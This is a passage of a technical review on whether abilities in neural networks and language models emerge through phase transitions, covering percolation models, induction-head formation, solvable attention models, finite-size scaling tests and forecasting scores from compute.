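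Based on these experiments, Lubana and colleagues define emergence more strictly than usual. They call an ability emergent if performance on a task that needs it improves discontinuously, several tasks improve at the same time, and these improvements coincide with the network learning some regularity in the data. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic would not qualify by itself, since nobody has identified a regularity that the model learned at that point. The definition is useful because it requires something like an order parameter. But "discontinuously" fits their theory badly, since percolation produces a kink rather than a jump, and the third phase began with a change of slope. Their preprint required only "nonlinear" improvement, which fits the theory better.

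### How well the predicted delay fits

To test the square-root law, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties. They plotted performance against the number of training steps divided by a power of the number of properties. With the right power, the curves for all the languages should start to rise at the same point.

For descriptive constraints, the best-fitting exponent was 0.5, as predicted. Doubling the number of entities or using two classes instead of ten did not change it. The number of properties had no effect on when the network learned grammar and verbs, as expected if those are separate regularities.

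The prediction failed for unscrambling sentences that describe an entity. The best power for this task was 1.5, so doubling the properties delays the ability by a factor of 2.8. Fitting two straight lines to each curve and using the point where they meet gave 1.4. The preprint reports that the power moved close to 2 with 1,800 entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these values, but suspect that the network also has to learn a mechanism for unscrambling. A measure of how highly the network ranks the right property supports this, because it lined up at a power of 0.5 even within this task. The network may learn which properties are plausible well before it can use them to order a sentence.

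The success is also less decisive than it may appear. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so a power of 0.5 predicts that its onset comes only 1.6 times later. Lubana and colleagues judged the fit by whether the curves lined up. For one measure, the average probability of a valid property, any power between 0.5 and 1 seemed plausible until they looked more closely at the onset.

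The timing is a bigger problem. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which described an entity. That gave 3.2 descriptive sentences per class, enough to produce 400 links in about 125 steps. The third phase began after about 10,000 steps, 80 times as many. By then the network had been trained on about 32,000 descriptive sentences per class, more than the 24,300 different pairs per class that the language contains.

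Perhaps one sighting is not enough to learn a pair. Lubana and colleagues assume that it takes at least four when they estimate what memorization could achieve. If a link forms only at the fourth sighting, the threshold moves to roughly step 7,300, close to the observed onset. But the scaling also changes, because each pair comes up less often when there are more properties, and four sightings take much longer to collect. Doubling the number of properties would then delay the onset by a factor of 1.8, a power of about 0.85. Requiring four sightings therefore corrects the predicted time but loses the correct power that the one-sighting version gave. The theory could get both right if each sighting had a small fixed chance of leaving a lasting link, about 1 in 80, but nobody has measured such a chance.

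The preprint notes that the threshold for community detection, the problem of recovering hidden groups from a random graph, also scales as a square root, so this scaling is not unique to percolation.

### The same idea applied to skills

In these experiments the control parameter is the amount of training data, and enlarging the network adds no links. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, connect percolation to model size. The nodes in their graph are skills, and two skills are linked if they occur together often enough in the training text. They derive that the best way to use more compute is to enlarge the dataset in proportion to the model, and the extra text makes the graph denser. Once there is enough compute, a large cluster forms, and the model can suddenly combine most pairs of skills. Advanced skills require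 more basic ones, so the theory predicts several sudden rises in ability with plateaus between them.

The theory assumes, without argument, that combining skills is transitive. By this assumption, if the text contains rhymed recipes and recipes in French, the model should be able to write rhymes in French. That may often be true, but the predicted threshold requires it to hold along chains of any length.

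### Data that form clusters themselves

Percolation can also describe the structure of the data, regardless of how much of it a network has seen. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) treats every possible input as a point on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule gives the right output for both. Chess positions and Python code would belong to separate clusters because they require different behaviour. Brill treats the links as random, arguing that the format of the input has no particular relation to the structure of the world it describes.

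If links are sparse, the data consist of many separate clusters, each corresponding to a skill in the quantization model. If links are dense, one cluster contains nearly everything, and a larger network improves by approximating a single function more finely. At the threshold, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2). Brill derives from this that the k-th largest cluster has size proportional to k^(−2). This is the power law that Michaud and colleagues had to assume in the quantization model, here with α = 1.

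However, the step from cluster sizes to ranks looks mistaken. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as itself, which falls with size s as s^(−3/2). Brill uses the share of points in such clusters, which falls as s^(−1/2). Calculating rank k from the number of clusters makes size proportional to k^(−2/3), so the tenth cluster is 22% as large as the first, compared with 1% under Brill's formula. The exponent −2/3 corresponds to a negative α, but the quantization model requires a positive α.

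Brill tested the theory with nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters, and the results matched the predictions. But the simulation grew each cluster from a random starting point, and a random point is more likely to lie in a large cluster, so the test had the same bias. Brill's predicted exponent for data, 0.5, is also higher than the 0.28 that DeepMind measured for language models and the 0.37 that other researchers got by reanalysing the measurements. Brill interprets the gap as a sign that training could be more efficient.

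Brill's *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2024, revised 2025) applies the percolation model to features inside networks. It predicts that when data form many clusters, a network needs many features that identify an input's cluster, as well as features that locate the input within that cluster. If the data form a single, very densely linked cluster, the network needs only the second kind. Brill finds this broadly consistent with published studies of language models, which have found, for example, neurons that respond to French text.

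In Brill's model, the density of links is fixed for a given dataset, so training does not move it across the percolation threshold. The model is therefore a proposed explanation of smooth scaling laws and does not predict when an ability will appear. Brill argues that real datasets probably lie near the threshold, because data far below it allow little generalization and data far above it are very inefficient to learn. Searching natural data for the clusters the model describes remains future work.

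### From a path to an inference

*From Approximation to Emergence* formulates the percolation theory as the claim that a capability appears if and only if the graph of learned regularities percolates. But a path through this graph shows only that the data contain enough information for an inference. To make the inference, the network also needs a mechanism that combines the links.

How many links it can combine affects the prediction. An entity reaches a share of roughly p^(2n+1)·(EK)^n of the properties by paths of 2n + 1 links. Setting this to a fixed value gives the amount of data the network needs:

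| Longest path the network can use | Links needed grow as | Delay if the properties double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link (memorized pairs) | EK | 2.0 |
| 3 links | (EK)^(2/3) | 1.6 |
| 5 links | (EK)^(3/5) | 1.5 |
| Any length | (EK)^(1/2) | 1.4 |

The square-root law thus assumes that the network can follow arbitrarily long chains, which seems unlikely with only two layers. Chains of three links, as in the example of the sneezing lawyer, would be more realistic. Over the range of languages that Lubana and colleagues tested, the two assumptions predict delays of 1.6 and 1.9, a difference their method could barely detect.

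Experiments on chains of facts show that a network often fails to generalize even when a path connects the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with questions that combine two facts, such as where a person's spouse was born. It cites earlier work in which transformers learned to answer new questions of this kind only if the training data contained more than about 5.4 two-fact examples for each individual fact. In a natural dataset, the ratio is only about 0.5. When researchers raised it to 6.25 by adding links, the network generalized to new combinations, but it still failed to combine facts it had seen only individually, even though the links between them were present.

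A related dispute concerns graphs presented to a trained model in its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words on a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B long random walks between neighbouring words. Once the prompt was long enough, the model's internal representations of the words took on the shape of the grid, and shortly afterwards its accuracy at naming a valid next word rose quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model infers the structure of the graph. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a rival explanation by Arditi, who attributes the whole rise to attention heads that count which word followed which. The task cannot show whether models follow longer paths, because a valid next word is always a direct neighbour.

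### What real text would have to show

Links in real text are far from random because a few words occur very often, and these hubs lower the threshold. If 18 of the 1,800 properties in a class account for half of its links, the threshold falls from about 400 links to about 80. If the links are even more concentrated, the threshold can practically vanish, leaving no onset to predict.

Real classes also overlap, whereas those of Lubana and colleagues share no properties. Lawyers and telephones can both be old, so a path leads from "lawyer" through "old" and "telephone" to "rings". If any path between two words were enough, a network above the threshold would accept nearly any combination of words. Its output has to depend on how many links two words share, so community detection is a better analogy for natural language than percolation.

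Lubana and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the Pythia models, whose training text and checkpoints are public. A researcher would extract pairs of nouns and descriptive words from the text in the order in which the model saw them, and record when each plausible but unseen pair first became connected, and by how long a path. If the theory is right, the model's preference for such a pair over an implausible one should begin to rise at that time. The comparison should use words of equal frequency, because frequent words become connected sooner and the model also learns them sooner for other reasons.

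An experiment that alters the training text would be more convincing. One could train a small model without the sentences that bridge separate clusters, and another without an equal number of sentences that use equally common words but bridge nothing. The percolation model predicts that only the first deletion would delay generalization much. One could also increase the number of properties a hundredfold. This should delay the transition by a factor of 10 under the square-root law, about 22 under inference over three links, and 100 under pure memorization.

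## Abrupt formation of attention patterns

A transformer uses attention to combine information from distant words. Without it, the transformer can't make an inference that depends on connecting those words, even if the text contains every link the inference needs. Some attention patterns form within a short stretch of training. Physicists have also solved simplified models in which the best attention pattern changes abruptly as the amount of data grows.

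### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head gives a score to each position it can draw information from. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^s for a score s. The head then uses these weights to sum information from those positions and passes the result to later layers.

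Suppose a story has mentioned the name Dursley, which is split into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". When "Durs" comes up again, two heads can work together to predict "ley". The first, a previous-token head, copies the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position of "ley" records that "Durs" came before. The second, the induction head, sits in a later layer. It gives a high score to positions whose record matches the current token, in this case the position of "ley", and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

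### A narrow window early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers throughout training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was 1 to 2% of training.

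The window appears as a small bump even in the total loss, because repeated text is common. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" during the window, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

One-layer models never formed induction heads, because an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could score each position partly by the token before it, without a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than with the original architecture. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

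The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 saved copies of each to examine. They also point out that both changes could have a common cause. If the window is when a model first learns to combine its layers, other mechanisms that need several layers could form at the same time.

### Gradual parts with a sudden joint effect

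*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the sudden change in a two-layer network. Each input contained eight labeled items followed by a new item from the same class as one of them, and the network had to predict the new item's label out of 32 possible labels. The network first learned slowly to guess one of the labels in the input, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then rose sharply, just as both heads formed.

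Reddy's simplified model shows why the heads depend on each other. Let w be the weight that the first head puts on the preceding token, and β the strength with which the second head responds to a match. The correct label gets the score y = β·w, and its share of the second head's attention is e^y/(e^y + 16), because the attention is also spread over the other 16 tokens.

| Weight w on the preceding token | Attention to the correct label, β = 0 | Attention to the correct label, β = 6 |
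|---|---|---|
| 11% (no preference) | 6% | 11% |
| 100% | 6% | 96% |

Improving either head alone has little effect. As in the network that multiplies two weights, each part learns slowly until the other has grown. How well the output layer decodes the label is a third factor in the product. This factor can grow first because, even before the heads improve, it helps the network limit its guesses to the labels in the input. When Reddy included every possible label in each input, which made this guessing useless, only two of six networks learned the task properly. Guessing among the labels therefore acts as a first step, much like the first term of a staircase function.

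Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of explanation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a similar task with images of handwritten characters. They identified three parts of the circuit: the previous-token head, the matching step, and the copying of the label to the output. They supplied some of these in finished form from the start of training, so that the network had to learn only the rest. When it had to learn only the copying, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve, and when it had to learn only the matching, the curve was nearly as smooth. When it had to learn both, the loss still dropped suddenly, over about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

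In the experiment, adding more classes of character delayed the drop by slowing the matching step, and adding more labels delayed it by slowing the copying.

All eight heads in the second layer learned to behave like induction heads to some degree. The network got about 98% of the answers right with only the strongest head, and did about as well with only the other seven. Removing one head at a time could therefore lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that most of them do nothing. The sudden drop also occurred when the second layer had only one working head, so it does not require many heads to form together.

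Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training, and found that three of these dimensions account for the formation of the induction head. The time this takes grows with the square of the context length. We can't tell from this scaling whether the change is a phase transition, because a crossover can have an equally precise timescale.

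### The landscape of attention patterns

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) address that question without considering training time. They ask which attention pattern is most probable after a given number P of training sequences. Their network has one layer with one attention head and only has to learn the previous-token step. Each input is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and the correct output at each position is the token before it. For the first position, the correct output is the last token in the sequence.

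The calculation starts from a prior, an assumption about the weights before training, which here favours small weights. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give a posterior, the probability of each attention pattern given the data. The most probable pattern has the lowest S, the negative logarithm of this probability. Requiring large weights raises a pattern's S, while predicting the training labels well lowers it. The effect of predicting the labels well grows with P.

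With L = 25, an attention pattern is a table of 625 numbers. Because the task treats all positions alike, Lavie and colleagues could reduce the table to two order parameters:

G = c₁·(attend evenly to all positions) + c₂·(attend only to the previous token).

With softmax, the weights at each position must add up to 1, so only one free number is left. It can be expressed as the share p of attention that goes to the previous token. If the score of that token exceeds the others by s, then

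p = e^s/(e^s + L − 1).

The penalty in S grows as s², while the benefit grows roughly as P·p² as long as p is small. For L = 25, raising s from 0 to 1 lifts p from 4% to 10%, and raising it from 1 to 2 lifts p to 24%. The second step adds three times the penalty of the first but gives about five times the benefit. Further increases eventually give less benefit because there is a limit to how good the predictions can get. For some values of P, the landscape therefore has two minima, one where the preference for the previous token is weak and one where it is strong.

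As P grows, the minimum with the strong preference gets deeper, and near 300 sequences it becomes the lower of the two. The most probable pattern then jumps from nearly even attention to copying in a first-order transition, and the loss drops with it. S is multiplied by a large factor proportional to L, so even a small difference in depth makes the pattern at the lower minimum far more probable. The jump becomes perfectly sharp as this factor goes to infinity.

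Lavie and colleagues also solved the model for linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights, without softmax. Near zero, the penalty and the benefit then both grow as the square of the score, so no barrier separates weak attention from strong. For L = 25 and V = 5, the theory predicts a continuous transition at about 23 sequences, where c₁ starts to grow from zero. The head then averages over the whole sequence, so its output reflects how common each token is but not which one came last. Around 320 sequences, copying gradually begins to replace averaging. S stays the same if c₁ and c₂ both change sign, but the network already broke this symmetry at the first transition by settling on one sign, so the second change is a crossover.

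### Sampling and ordinary training

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks for each of 14 dataset sizes between 1 and 800 sequences. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm, then continued with Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent. Given enough time, the network visits each pattern with the frequency given by the posterior. With both methods, the order parameters for softmax attention closely matched the theory. Those for linear attention deviated mainly near the crossover, where the sampled patterns fluctuated widely.

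The two checks are not fully independent, because the sampling started from the networks that Adam had trained. If a high barrier separates two minima, the sampler may stay near its starting point for a very long time. With linear attention, some Adam runs also got stuck in a worse minimum. Lavie and colleagues excluded these runs from the Adam results, using only their loss to identify them.

With softmax, every run reached the best minimum. This is surprising for a first-order transition, where some networks should get stuck in the old state. The likely reason is that the two minima coexist only over a narrow range. Setting both constants for the expected size of the weights to 1 reproduces the theory's thresholds for linear attention. With the same values, the softmax formula has two minima only between about 265 and 295 sequences, and 275 was the only tested size in that range. The experiment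 therefore supports the predicted jump, but provides little evidence about whether training would find the better pattern if the old one remained stable over a wide range.

### From position to meaning

That question matters more in an earlier model of attention. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) studied sentences of two tokens, where each token is a list of d random numbers. A teacher mixes the tokens based partly on their positions and partly on their content, which stands for meaning. The student has a single attention layer, and the control parameter is the number of training sentences divided by d.

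The landscape again has two main minima. The student's weights overlap only with the code for position in one (the positional solution) and only with the teacher's weights for content in the other (the semantic solution). The positional solution has the lower training loss until the amount of data passes a critical value, where the best solution becomes the semantic one and both overlaps jump. The more the teacher relies on position, the more data the switch requires. In one example, the student did worse than a simple position-only model below the threshold and outperformed it only after the switch.

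Cui and colleagues had to start gradient descent close to these minima to reach them. They started from the teacher's own weights to find the semantic solution, but nobody would know those weights in practice. From random starts, training could end in either minimum or get stuck in another one. The theory therefore gives the amount of data at which attending to meaning becomes the best solution, but does not predict when a network will learn that solution.

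### Several heads and natural text

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, extended this approach to several heads. In their task, the network has to pick out the one token in each sequence that carries a signal built from a few hidden directions. Using the replica method, they found that heads align with the hidden directions at critical ratios of training sequences to token dimensions, where the test error has a kink. When the directions differ in strength, the heads align with the strongest first and with the weaker ones in later transitions.

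When there is little data and only a small penalty on large weights, the heads fit chance features of the training set, which makes them differ from one another before any has learned a hidden direction. Different attention patterns therefore do not by themselves show that heads have learned separate, useful functions.

Catteau and colleagues also trained small versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on datasets of different sizes drawn from books and Wikipedia. From each run they kept the copy of the model with the lowest loss on held-out text and measured how often its best attention head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. This score rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. The resemblance to the solvable model is only qualitative, since the theory does not predict where the rise occurs in BERT. A steep rise at one model size could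 also be a crossover rather than a phase transition.

The induction heads of Olsson and colleagues are further from the theory. They need two layers that learn together, whereas Lavie and colleagues' main calculation covers one layer, and they leave open whether adding a second would change the type of transition. Lavie and colleagues also use random, equally common tokens and give the network the correct previous token as a label. A language model has to learn that copying is useful, and it has to do so from text in which some words are far more common than others.

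The control parameters also differ. Olsson and colleagues varied training time, while Lavie, Cui and Catteau varied the number of training examples. Both increase together in ordinary pretraining, so a sudden change could occur either because there are now enough data or because the parts of the circuit have grown large enough to reinforce one another. Training separate language models for as long as necessary on datasets of different sizes, as Catteau and colleagues did with BERT, could help distinguish these explanations for induction heads.

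## Tests that tell a transition from a steep curve, applied to trained networks

Physicists can't observe an infinite system, so they need other ways to distinguish a phase transition from a steep crossover. Five tests are useful for neural networks:

1. Measure the ability continuously, for example by the probability of the correct answer. If the jump disappears, it came from the scoring rule.
2. Enlarge the system. A transition gets sharper, but a crossover does not.
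3. Look inside the network for an order parameter that changes at the same point as the behaviour.
4. Repeat the experiment many times near the threshold. If two solutions coexist, as at a first-order transition, the runs should fall into two groups, and the outcome should depend on where training started.
5. Compare the curves of systems of different sizes. They should coincide after one common rescaling.

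### Finite-size scaling, and what the solvable models pass

In finite-size scaling, physicists measure the same curve in systems of several sizes n. They then look for one threshold c and one exponent a that make all the curves coincide when plotted against

(x − c)·n^a,

where x is the control parameter. If a is positive, the curve gets steeper without limit as n grows.

Learning one hidden direction is a good example. For an information exponent of 3 in d dimensions, let τ be the training time divided by √d. The overlap during the plateau is then

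m = 1/((1 − τ)·√d).

The curves for all values of d coincide when plotted against (1 − τ)·√d, so the threshold is 1 and the exponent is ½.

The p^L curves for exact-match scoring also coincide after a sideways shift along the logarithmic axis, without any stretching. Coinciding curves are therefore not enough to show a transition, because the stretching needed to make them coincide must also grow with the size of the system.

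| Model | Sudden in a continuous measure? | Sharper in larger systems? | Order parameter | Two solutions coexist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match scoring (p^L) | No | No | None | No |
| Product of two weights | Steep | No | The product | No |
| One hidden direction, exponent 3 | Yes | Yes, relative to the length of the run | Overlap | No |
| Percolation | A kink | Yes | Share of the graph in the large cluster | No |
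| Binary perceptron | Yes | Yes | Overlap | Yes |
| One-layer softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Attention to the previous token | Yes |

Two groups of runs can appear even if no solutions compete. With one hidden direction and an exponent of 3, runs that start with a negative overlap stall near zero, so half of all runs fail. Random escape times also split the runs, because if every run stops at the same step, some have left the plateau and others haven't. Hysteresis is better evidence of coexistence. To test for it, one could train a network with plenty of data, gradually remove data, and check whether it keeps a solution that a new network trained on the reduced data would no longer find.

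A peak in the fluctuations between runs is also weak evidence of a transition. Suppose the ability rises along the same smooth curve in every run, but slightly earlier in some than in others. The runs then differ most where the curve is steepest, so the fluctuations peak there without any transition. At a real transition, the variance between runs multiplied by the system size keeps growing as the system gets larger.

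Researchers have rarely applied finite-size scaling to trained transformers. Bi and colleagues did so in their grokking experiments, and found that the change became sharper with increasing size, but the runs did not separate into two groups.

### Two groups of training runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the networks formed one group that handled the longer sums well and another that mostly failed. The most common accuracy among networks of the same size jumped at a certain size. The average accuracy and the share of networks scoring above 20% accuracy rose more gradually, except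 for a step between two and three layers.

Researchers usually train only one network per size, which can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the probability that a network learns an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. With one run per size, the plot shows a single jump from failure to success 57% of the time, and the jump can fall in any of four places. In another 41% of cases, the ability appears at one size and is missing at a larger one. Averaging over many runs removes the false jump but hides the split between networks that learned the ability and those that didn't, so an average of 50% may not describe any of the networks.

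Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, because exact-match scoring alone could have created the two groups. This measure varies continuously and does not compound over a long answer, and the two groups remained when they used it.

The split into two groups appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. One-layer networks failed on the longer sums at every width, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the task requires a minimum capacity, well below the size at which most networks succeed. But depth can only increase by whole layers, so we can't tell whether the change with depth is a jump or just steep.

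Some of the failed networks might also have succeeded with more training. The researchers stopped training once the networks had mastered the training lengths, but in grokking, generalization can come much later.

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10% MMLU, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20% MMLU, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level at 10% MMLU.

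The loss on the exam questions also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The pretraining loss of the same copies had one smooth peak. But the copies near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether models learn the subjects suddenly.

A task on English grammar gives clearer evidence of competing solutions. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. On test sentences that separate the rules, a network scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the other. With six layers, most of the 80 networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, but with three layers they formed a single group around 70%. Some networks learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences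 in the training data favoured the correct one. Both rules fully solve the ambiguous examples, so this resembles coexistence more closely than the failures on long sums do. The experiment did not test for hysteresis.

Full pretraining runs may vary less. In a 2025 study cited in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages in runs with different seeds, though some runs differed substantially.

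### Looking for an order parameter in language models

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT from three random seeds and measured how well its attention heads linked each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. While the loss was still falling, the models began improving quickly at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These changes also appeared in continuous measures.

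To test whether the attention pattern matters, Chen and colleagues penalized attention between grammatically connected words. When they kept the penalty on throughout training, the models never made the sudden gain in grammar. This is good evidence that the models need this kind of attention to learn grammar, but it does not show that the attention has to form suddenly.

The attention pattern also seems to compete with another strategy. Under the penalty, the loss had an earlier drop around step 6,000. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than normal training, although the advantage faded in longer runs.

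BERT therefore passes the tests for a continuous measure and an order parameter. All the models were the same size, so we don't know whether the change gets sharper in larger models. Chen and colleagues also located each change at the sharpest bend in a curve, but a smooth crossover also has a sharpest bend.

Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss on each token between directions in weight space and found sudden changes that are invisible in the total loss. When they grouped tokens by loss curve in their addition experiment, tokens that required carrying made up 97% of one group from the split curves, but at most 51% of any group from the ordinary curves. In 36% of the groups from the split curves, the sharpest bend came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. No group from the ordinary curves had its sharpest bend that late.

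They repeated the analysis on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Many of the split curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

This is evidence of hidden structure in training, but weaker evidence of sudden abilities. If the ordinary loss on a token falls smoothly, the model's prediction of that token also improves smoothly, even if the loss changes abruptly along one direction. The method also drops tokens whose loss rises along the direction being analyzed, which on average removed about half of the tokens, so increases in loss along other directions may offset some of the remaining sudden improvements.

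### Weaker claims of phase transitions

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, using five seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and several other word statistics changed at about the same time, but the training loss stayed smooth.

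Their main order parameter was the variance of the number of correct words in a 21-word window, divided by the mean number. This ratio is 1 for rare, independent events. For correct words it started near 1 and ended below 1, while for incorrect words it did the opposite. A gradual rise in accuracy is enough to produce this reversal, which Hong and Hong interpret as a reorganization of the model. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 10% to 90%, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The agreement between the two ratios is therefore not independent evidence. The rise in word length could still be a real transition, but the experiment covered only one model size, and Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling to future work.

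*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) compares tokens to the spins in a model magnet, where each spin is an arrow in N dimensions that interacts with its neighbours. The paper defines the energy of a text from the products of its token vectors and plots it against the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next token. In six Qwen2.5 models, the energy curve bent near a temperature of 1.2, where readable text turned into nonsense. This may be a transition in text generation, but it is unrelated to gaining an ability, since the user sets the temperature after training. All the texts had 1,024 tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the bend sharpens in longer texts.

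Sun and Haghighat also claim a transition in model size at about 7 billion parameters. Above the critical temperature, the energy fell again in the three smaller models but stayed high in the three larger ones, and they infer that only the larger models recognize their output as nonsense. Three models on each side are too few to locate a transition. The smaller models also use one table of vectors both to read and to predict tokens, while the larger ones use separate tables. Since the energy is calculated from token vectors, this design difference might explain why the energy behaved differently.

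*Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) describes abilities with S-shaped curves, each with a threshold and a sharpness. It reports that this form held in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities, and that it predicted new results four times as accurately as a power law. But a good fit to an S-curve does not establish a transition. The product of two weights follows an exact S-curve during training without a transition, and exact-match scoring produces a similar shape. A power law is also easy to beat when scores level off at both ends, because a power law cannot level off at both ends.

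The same work reports that curves from different architectures coincided, with 94% of the variance explained. If each curve has its own fitted threshold and sharpness, the agreement is unsurprising, because shifting and stretching S-curves of the same form separately can always make them coincide. Finite-size scaling is much stricter because it allows only one threshold and one exponent for all system sizes.

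### Emergence as a new compact description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a system has emergent properties if a new, much simpler description predicts its behaviour without the lower-level details. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows from quantities such as pressure, without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense requires no sudden change. They also argue that neither surprise nor abruptness makes an ability emergent, since a program may start working suddenly just because someone adds its last missing loop.

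They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- a new organization that arises as the number of parts grows;
- a rapid or discontinuous change that produces a new organization;
- compressed internal representations that the system uses;
- new basic elements for encoding regularities;
- the use of abilities from one task to solve others.

The solvable models come close to this standard by construction. In the teacher-student model, the overlap summarizes thousands of weights and determines the error. In online training with one hidden direction, its current value also predicts how it will grow.

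Among language-model results, Krakauer and colleagues name the work on BERT as a candidate because a new grammatical structure forms inside the network as the loss drops. But Chen and colleagues found that the attention score did not correlate with models' abilities across random seeds. This counts against the candidate, because a variable that can stand in for the individual weights should predict which models are better at grammar.

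Krakauer and colleagues are more persuaded by work in preparation by Guth and Ménard on image networks, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed qualitatively at the point where the test loss peaked before falling again. They also consider OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal model of the board. They are unsure whether this counts, because other researchers describe the internal model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

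The other results fall short. The two grammar rules in Zhao and colleagues' experiments predict a network's answers to new sentences very compactly, but nobody has identified the internal variable that separates the two groups. Kangaslahti and colleagues found directions in weight space that might be new basic elements, but did not show that a few of them are enough to predict what the model does.

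This standard is useful for deciding whether researchers understand an ability, but less useful for deciding whether the ability can appear without warning. A model could suddenly acquire a dangerous ability through a mechanism that has no compact description.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) takes a more permissive view, arguing that neural networks' abilities are emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of individual neurons, and that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss this point. But by that criterion, an ability that improves steadily is as emergent as one that jumps. The solvable models also show that such derivations are sometimes possible.

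## Forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller models

Developers would like to know where a steep rise in ability will happen before paying for a larger model, whether or not the rise counts as a phase transition. The usual forecast first predicts the larger model's pretraining loss from its training compute, then predicts its benchmark score from that loss.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

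Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, made such forecasts with 104 models that they trained themselves, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For models with the same number of training tokens per parameter, they fitted the loss as

L = L∞ + λ·C^(−η),

where C is the training compute and L∞ is the floor. They then fitted the average error rate on a set of benchmarks as

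error = ε − k·e^(−γL).

The other symbols are constants estimated from the smaller models. Inserting the first formula into the second gives an error rate for any amount of compute.

Both steps worked well for averages. The first predicted the loss of a model that took 300 times as much compute to train as all the models in the fit combined, and was off by 0.7%. Together, the two steps predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 tasks, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model. The prediction was off by 0.05% to 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training dataset.

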